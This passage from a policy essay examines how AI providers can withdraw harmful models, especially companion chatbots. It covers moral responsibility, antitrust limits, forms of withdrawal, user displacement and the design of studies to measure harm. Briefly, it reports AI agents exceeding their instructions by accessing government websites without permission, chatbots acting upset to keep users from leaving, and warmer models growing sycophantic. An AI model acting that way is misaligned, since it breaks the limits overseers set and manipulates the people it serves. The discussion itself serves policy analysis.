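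OpenAI's other decision that month, to pause training of its most advanced models, may have been more expensive. It paused the training after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Both decisions came during a wider industry push to slow down, and OpenAI announced the shelving the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company may have found it easier to hold back because others were promising to do the same.

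### Responsibility for harm that others would have done

So far the question has been whether a withdrawal reduces harm. A provider might also ask whether it is to blame for harm that would have happened anyway. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, often using weapons work as an example.

In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should probably take it. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. An AI provider that keeps a harmful companion chatbot because its rivals are worse is in George's position, and it also earns money from the chatbot.

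Jonathan Glover and M. J. Scott-Taggart addressed the excuse in a pair of 1975 papers, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, but he insisted on counting every consequence, including the example an act sets for other people. He also imagined 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each tiny contribution to a large harm counts in proportion to its size. The same reasoning applies to the five providers who each add 10%.

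Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) deals with cases where one person's choice makes no difference. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In the example of the two providers, looking at each one separately accounts for only two of the 20 events, whereas under Parfit's approach the pair is responsible for all 20.

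Someone who cares only about results could accept this and still say that it does not help the provider decide what to do now, since the provider controls only its own model. If withdrawing it really would send vulnerable people to something worse, they would suffer so that the provider could avoid doing harm itself. This seems right about the immediate decision, provided the evidence is good. But the provider remains responsible for the harm its model continues to do. It still owes those users warnings, a safer successor and an honest attempt to get its rivals to act as well, because its argument implies that joint action would work where acting alone does not.

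### Closing the alternatives by agreement or law

A joint standard or a law can make withdrawal more effective by leaving users fewer services to move to, even if some remain. Suppose the two providers withdraw together, but a third service with a harm rate of 25 per 1,000 users refuses to join. If 10% of their 2,000 users move there and the rest stop, those who move experience five harmful events, so the joint withdrawal still prevents 15 of the original 20. The benefit would disappear only if at least 40% moved.

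A law, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps, leaves fewer such holdouts. Anthropic thinks it would be best for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers, under rules that are consistent across countries. Neither a law nor an agreement can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A rule that covers only closed models may therefore delay harms that depend on the most advanced abilities by little more than the time open-weight models take to catch up.

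Voluntary agreements could also violate US antitrust law, which lets a company decide on its own to sell less but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The claim may be hard to establish, because similar statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. But the threat of such a lawsuit could discourage a company from saying publicly that it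 would withdraw a feature if its rivals did the same.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could also use a broad exemption to keep prices high or exclude new competitors.

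Until there is such guidance, a provider probably runs the least risk if it decides on its own whether to withdraw a model, publishes the evidence of harm, and asks a regulator to apply the same rule to everyone. It can also share its test for the harmful behaviour so that rivals can check their own models. Agreeing with rivals on which models to withdraw, or when, would be much harder to defend.

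## Choosing how to withdraw a model and checking the result

A provider that decides to act has six main options, from switching the model off the same day to repairing it while people keep using it. They differ in how quickly they reduce harm from the old model and in how many users they push towards something less safe. The table gives rough judgements based on the cases so far, because nobody seems to have compared the options in a trial.

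| Form of withdrawal | How soon harm on the old model falls | Risk of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | Within hours | High, unless users already know and accept a successor |
| Shrinking time limit | Over days or weeks, mostly for heavy users | Moderate |
| Closure to new users first | Slowly, since existing users stay | Low |
| Exclusion of a high-risk group | Within hours for that group, if the provider can identify it | High within the group |
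| Removal of the harmful function | Within days, if the function is separable | Low for most users, high for those who wanted that function |
| Repair in place | Once the repair works | Low, unless users dislike the result |

### Shutdowns, time limits and closure to newcomers

Anthropic received the order about Fable 5 at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting every minute, and the last reply came just before 10pm, about four and a half hours after the order. Customers had no time to prepare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which probably helps explain why few developers seem to have left.

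Closing a model to newcomers is much slower but disrupts few users. OpenAI is taking roughly this approach to ending its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own versions of its models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model for 60 days lost it on 2 July. Active customers can train new versions until 6 January 2027 and run existing ones until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

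OpenAI did not give safety as the reason, but a provider could close a harmful companion chatbot in the same order. In the second invented example, closing the model only to new users would prevent about 166 harmful events in the first year, whereas a full shutdown would add about 90. However, existing users would still suffer 990 harmful events a year.

A shrinking time limit, which Character.AI used before its ban on teenagers, mainly affects the heaviest users. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. One poster reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. If all of that was on the app, a limit of two hours a day would cut it by 84%, but would not affect someone who chats for half an hour each evening.

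Heavy users may turn to another chatbot to fill the hours they lose. While lowering the limit, the provider can ask them about this and pause the reductions if many are moving to a dangerous service, a chance it would not get with a sudden shutdown.

### Targeting a group, a function or a fault

Excluding only the people at greatest risk can be the worst option, even though it seems an obvious compromise. If the provider in the second example excluded only its attached users, their harmful events would rise by 360 a year, from 800 to 1,160. A full shutdown would increase the total by 256, because casual users would benefit from the safer successor. Withdrawing the model from casual users alone would reduce the total from 990 to 886.

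Leaving a dangerous model with the people it harms most is uncomfortable, and the arithmetic supports it only on the assumption that half of them would otherwise choose the imitator. A provider should check that assumption before it exempts a high-risk group from the withdrawal. If the assumption holds, the provider should work on a repair or a successor that the group will accept, and restrict the most dangerous conversations in the meantime.

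Some young users drew a similar distinction. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some posters supported limits on sexual material but objected to also losing the comfort and creative play. One stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan to verify age. The researchers could not confirm anyone's age, and the posts do not show how common these views are.

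Removing only the harmful function leaves the rest of the product in place. In the smaller study, 17 posts came from teenagers who had stopped using Character.AI or lost interest because it had become too restrictive, including one who quit when the filter began blocking hugs. Only six posts described trying similar sites. We cannot calculate a diversion ratio from these counts, because Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", and stopped collecting in April 2025, before the ban. But the posts suggest that stricter filters lead some attached teenagers to give up the app without replacing it.

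Repairing the model keeps users with their current provider if the repair works and they accept the result. For some attached users, the update itself is a loss. One person in the larger study described a character as dead after a model change altered its personality.

Changing the model without telling anyone might prevent such reactions, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether harm fell. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed public documents from nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety evaluations. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it, although it recorded the upgrades in a changelog. A provider should give the repaired version its own name and date, then rerun the test that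 revealed the problem.

### When danger outweighs displacement

Waiting is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm later than it allows in the meantime. Suppose three months' notice would halve the imitator's share in the first invented example, from 10% to 5% of users, with the others choosing the successor. The harm rate after withdrawal would be 4.25 events per 1,000 users per year instead of 5.3. But keeping the old model for those three months, at a rate of 10, would cause about 1.2 more events per 1,000 users than withdrawing it immediately. The lower rate would take about 13 months after the withdrawal to prevent that many events.

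If the old model's rate were 50 and everything else stayed the same, waiting would cause about 11 extra events per 1,000, and its benefits would take more than ten years to offset them. The imitator, with a rate of 25, would also be safer than the old model, so displacement could not cancel the benefit of withdrawing it.

A provider should shut a model down at once if people may die or be seriously hurt during the notice period and the services users are likely to switch to are no more dangerous. It should also act at once when users want the output in order to harm someone else, since notice mostly gives them time to save copies. If only one function is dangerous, the provider can switch that off the same day and take longer over the rest.

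The hardest case is a model that endangers users who are attached to it and would probably move to something worse if it were withdrawn. An immediate shutdown may be wrong even though the danger is real. It seems better to block the most dangerous behaviour straight away, with trained staff ready to contact people in crisis, than to wait or remove the whole model.

### A successor, notice and a clear ending

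Offering an acceptable successor has the strongest evidence of any supporting measure, though little of that evidence comes from companion chatbots. Most developers who replaced a retired model stayed with its provider, and British patients who gave up co-proxamol could take safer painkillers instead. Users may judge a companion by qualities that no benchmark measures. One user in the larger Reddit study wanted a character back with its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation.

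A successor could keep that style without the old model's tendency to endorse delusions. But the study also cites research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, so the provider needs to test warmth and sycophancy together. It can let some attached users try the successor before anyone loses the old model.

The case for advance notice is stronger for software than for companion chatbots. Kim found that developers with more notice were less likely to miss the shutdown date. Companion users can use the time to say goodbye, but they can also spend it worrying or looking for an imitator. Namvarpour and colleagues reported that one teenager who expected an update could not sleep for fear that a chatbot "lover" would be gone by morning. A few weeks' notice may be a sensible compromise when there is no urgent danger, but nobody has tested that period against a longer or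 shorter one.

OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model, but three for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. If safety or compliance requires it to retire a model faster, it promises only "as much notice as reasonably possible". Some exception is necessary, since nobody should have to wait six months for protection from a dangerous model. But the policy does not define what counts as a safety concern or set a minimum notice period for one. A provider could set out in advance which findings would trigger a same-day shutdown, so it does not have to decide while customers are complaining.

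Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend making the end of a companion explicit and, where possible, letting the user choose when it happens. In their Reddit data, people who ended the relationship themselves tended to move on more easily, but this may be because they were already ready to leave. The paper's summary of response patterns also lists repeated attempts to fix the companion, even among people who had chosen to end the relationship, which fits poorly with the claim that choice brings closure.

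The same researchers designed screens for a final conversation. In one, the companion describes the relationship as having a beginning, a middle and an end, and tells the user that the skills they practised remain theirs. The researchers have not tested whether these screens help. Still, a provider can avoid an obvious mistake by saying plainly when a withdrawal is final and not hinting at a return it does not intend.

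Chatbots can also make leaving harder. Some characters in the larger study acted upset when users mentioned being away, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. The provider should turn off this behaviour before announcing the withdrawal date. It can also let people finish and save a story, which Namvarpour and colleagues suggest because video game players were less frustrated when they could save their progress before stopping. Losing a companion for good is different from pausing a game, so the benefit may be smaller.

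### Exported conversations and human help

Users who can export their conversations can keep the ones that matter to them, but they can also use the export to rebuild the companion on a less safe service. One person in the larger study copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another thought a character rebuilt on a different service would not feel like the same companion. The researchers acknowledge that giving users more control over their data might make them more independent or more attached.

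Giving users a readable archive seems a reasonable default, since they should not lose their own writing. The provider does not also have to supply a character file ready for use elsewhere. If it offers a transfer, it can move memories and character details into the successor model and let users decide what to leave behind.

AI users have no prescriber to guide them to a replacement, so human help has to come from someone else. In the smaller study, 36 of the 318 posts asked for advice on quitting, which suggests some demand for such help. Another 18 described using Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things. Human contact may have replaced the chatbot for these people, or they may have already been recovering and so found it easier to meet others.

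Namvarpour and colleagues suggest anonymous peer groups. These would need moderators, because users can also exchange instructions for rebuilding a companion, as Soulmate's users did. A list of phone numbers is unlikely to be enough for people at high risk. The provider could have counsellors available on the day of the withdrawal and contact those who had asked for support. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduces harm after an AI withdrawal.

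### Closing developer access

OpenAI closed developer access to GPT-4o in stages. It removed the version matching ChatGPT's in February 2026 and scheduled the original May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October. Wrapper services could therefore keep selling some form of GPT-4o for at least eight months after ChatGPT dropped it.

Closing both at once is technically possible, as the Fable 5 suspension showed, but it also breaks products that have nothing to do with the harm, such as a program that uses the model to sort invoices. For a risk limited to companionship, the provider could ban companion apps from using the model immediately and give other developers more time. That works only if the provider checks what its customers are building.

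The safety rule should also cover special arrangements, such as the dedicated capacity that OpenAI may offer some developers after a shutdown. This is useful in an ordinary retirement, but after a safety withdrawal it could let the developer of a wrapper keep selling the model.

No study has measured how much harm this step prevents. Some people who cannot get the old model from a wrapper will accept the successor, while others may choose an uncensored app that is more dangerous than the wrapper. Before deciding, the provider should ask attached users which they would do.

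### Planning the check before the withdrawal

Before withdrawing the model, the provider should write down what it will measure, in whom and for how long, and preferably publish the plan. Otherwise it can look at ten outcomes afterwards and report only the one that improved. The main outcome should be a harm, such as psychiatric emergencies or self-harm, rather than time spent on the app. Usage is mainly useful for explaining why harm rose or fell.

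A comparison group shows what would have happened without the withdrawal. The most reliable design would remove the model from randomly chosen users first and from the rest some months later. The delay is hard to justify if people are in immediate danger. If the provider has to withdraw the model in stages anyway, choosing the order at random is fair and makes the result much easier to interpret.

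If everyone loses the model at once, the provider can use difference-in-differences with a similar service that did not change. It should first check that harm on both services followed the same trend before the withdrawal. Without a comparison service, the provider can still use an interrupted time series, but this will be weaker evidence.

The provider should recruit volunteers before the withdrawal so that it can follow them across services. It could contact them after one week, three months and a year, and ask which services they use, how many hours they spend there and whether they have needed emergency help. A small payment would encourage people who have stopped using its products to keep replying.

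Some users will still stop replying, and they may be the ones who moved to the least safe providers. Suppose 400 attached users join the study, 300 reply after three months, and 60 of those are using an imitator. The imitator's share is 20% of the replies, but its share of the original group could be from 15%, if none of the 100 missing users are using it, to 40%, if all of them are. In the second example, the break-even share for attached users was 35%, so the missing replies could change the conclusion.

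The provider should keep the results for existing and future users separate, because harm can rise in one group while it falls in the other. Future users are harder to study, since most of the people who would have joined never appear in the provider's records. A survey of people who have recently started using any chatbot could show which services they chose and how they are doing. The provider could compare them with people who started a year earlier, allowing for other changes in the market.

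### Why falling complaints prove little

Users who move to another service have little reason to complain to the old provider, which usually won't see what happens to them. In the second invented example, users suffer 990 harmful events a year before the withdrawal and 1,246 afterwards. About 234 of those 1,246 happen on the successor and the rest on the imitator. A provider that counted only events on its own service would report a 76% fall, although the total had risen by 26%.

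A rise in complaints is no better a guide. Like the angry posts about Replika, complaints record distress rather than where people went.

### Who holds the data

No single organisation can see the full effect of a withdrawal. The provider knows who used the old model and how much. Rivals know who their new users are, but not necessarily where they came from, and an imitator has little reason to share what it knows. App stores have download figures, market research companies have panels that record which sites people visit, and hospitals have records of emergencies.

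An independent body could link these sources for people who consent. For instance, the provider could send it a list of participants, and a health agency could return the number of emergency visits in each group without identifying the patients. The study would need special protections for children, and it should not publish figures for groups so small that someone could recognise a participant. Public posts need care too, and Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased the quotations in their results so that readers could not easily find the original posts with a search.

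Inferring who belongs to a high-risk group cannot replace asking people. These researchers used a language model to identify posts by teenagers, and in a test on 1,000 posts it missed about a quarter of the ones teenagers had written. The posts it missed may differ from the ones it found.

Terms of service can also hinder independent researchers who want to compare the old model with its successor. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. Before withdrawing a model, the provider could promise approved researchers continued access to an unchanged copy, so that they can test it after the public loses access.

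### How many people the check needs

A study has to be large enough to detect the change it is looking for. For two equal groups, one that keeps the model and one that loses it, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who come to harm during the study, counting each person once. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, so if there were no real difference, one study in 20 would still wrongly find one. The value 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

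In the first invented example, the yearly rate fell from 10 to 5.3 per 1,000, so p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.0053. The study needs about 5,400 people in each group. If the outcome is a hundred times rarer, falling from 10 to 5.3 per 100,000, it needs about 540,000 in each group. In both studies, about 54 people in one group and 29 in the other would be expected to come to harm. The size of the study depends mainly on how many people must take part for that many events to occur.

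A small study can easily miss a large effect. With 1,000 people per group, the chance of detecting the fall from 10 to 5.3 per 1,000 would be about 23%, so finding no significant difference would not show that the withdrawal had failed. A short study has the same problem because fewer events occur. If the second group lost the model after three months, each group would need about 22,000 people.

For a very rare outcome such as suicide, even a popular model may not have enough users. The highest estimate of GPT-4o's remaining users was 800,000, fewer than the 1.08 million needed for two groups of 540,000. A provider could combine its results with those of other withdrawals, or use a more common outcome such as emergency visits, as long as it is a reliable sign of the rarer one.

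A study can be much smaller if it focuses on the people at greatest risk. In the second example, detecting the overall rise from 9.9 to 12.5 events per 1,000 would take about 26,500 people per group. Detecting the rise among attached users, from 160 to 232 per 1,000, would take about 470 per group. The provider would have to identify attached users before the withdrawal, and it should recruit more than 470 per group because some will drop out.

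### When to change course

The plan should also include the findings that would lead the provider to change its decision. Serious crises may justify action within days, before there are enough events for a statistical test. For slower harms, the plan can set dates for reviewing the results, because checking every week and reacting to the first bad figure would produce false alarms.

Restoring access makes sense if the evidence against the model turns out to be wrong, or if a repaired version passes the test that the original failed. It may also make sense if total harm has risen among existing users and many of them would come back. In that case the provider should restore the model only to those users, for a limited time, while it works on something better.

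Restoring the old model can also do harm, because people who have settled on the successor may return along with those who went to an imitator. In the second example, if half of the 2,500 attached users on the imitator came back to the old model, they would suffer 300 fewer events a year. If all 2,500 on the successor also came back, they would suffer 240 more, leaving a net reduction of only 60. Before restoring the model, the provider should ask both groups whether they would return.

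Access to a withdrawn model can return in stages, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June 2026. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with cloud platforms to follow. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal because of new safeguards and access rules. The timing depended on the government's decision rather than any measurement of where users had gone, but a provider could use the same stages to check for harm before widening access.

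If people are leaving because the successor is cold, forgetful or poor at the task, the provider should improve the successor rather than bring back the old model. The same applies if the successor causes more harm than the tests predicted. Interviewing people who tried the successor and left would probably be the quickest way to find out what to change.

The provider is justified in acting against an imitator when a large share of the remaining harm occurs on the imitator's service and that service fails the same safety test. If the service runs on the provider's own model, the provider can cut off its access. Otherwise, the provider can give the test results to regulators, app stores and payment companies. Someone independent should repeat the test before the provider acts, because the provider also gains from removing a competitor.

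If the results are too uncertain to decide between these responses, the provider should extend the study and say publicly that it does not yet know whether the withdrawal reduced harm.
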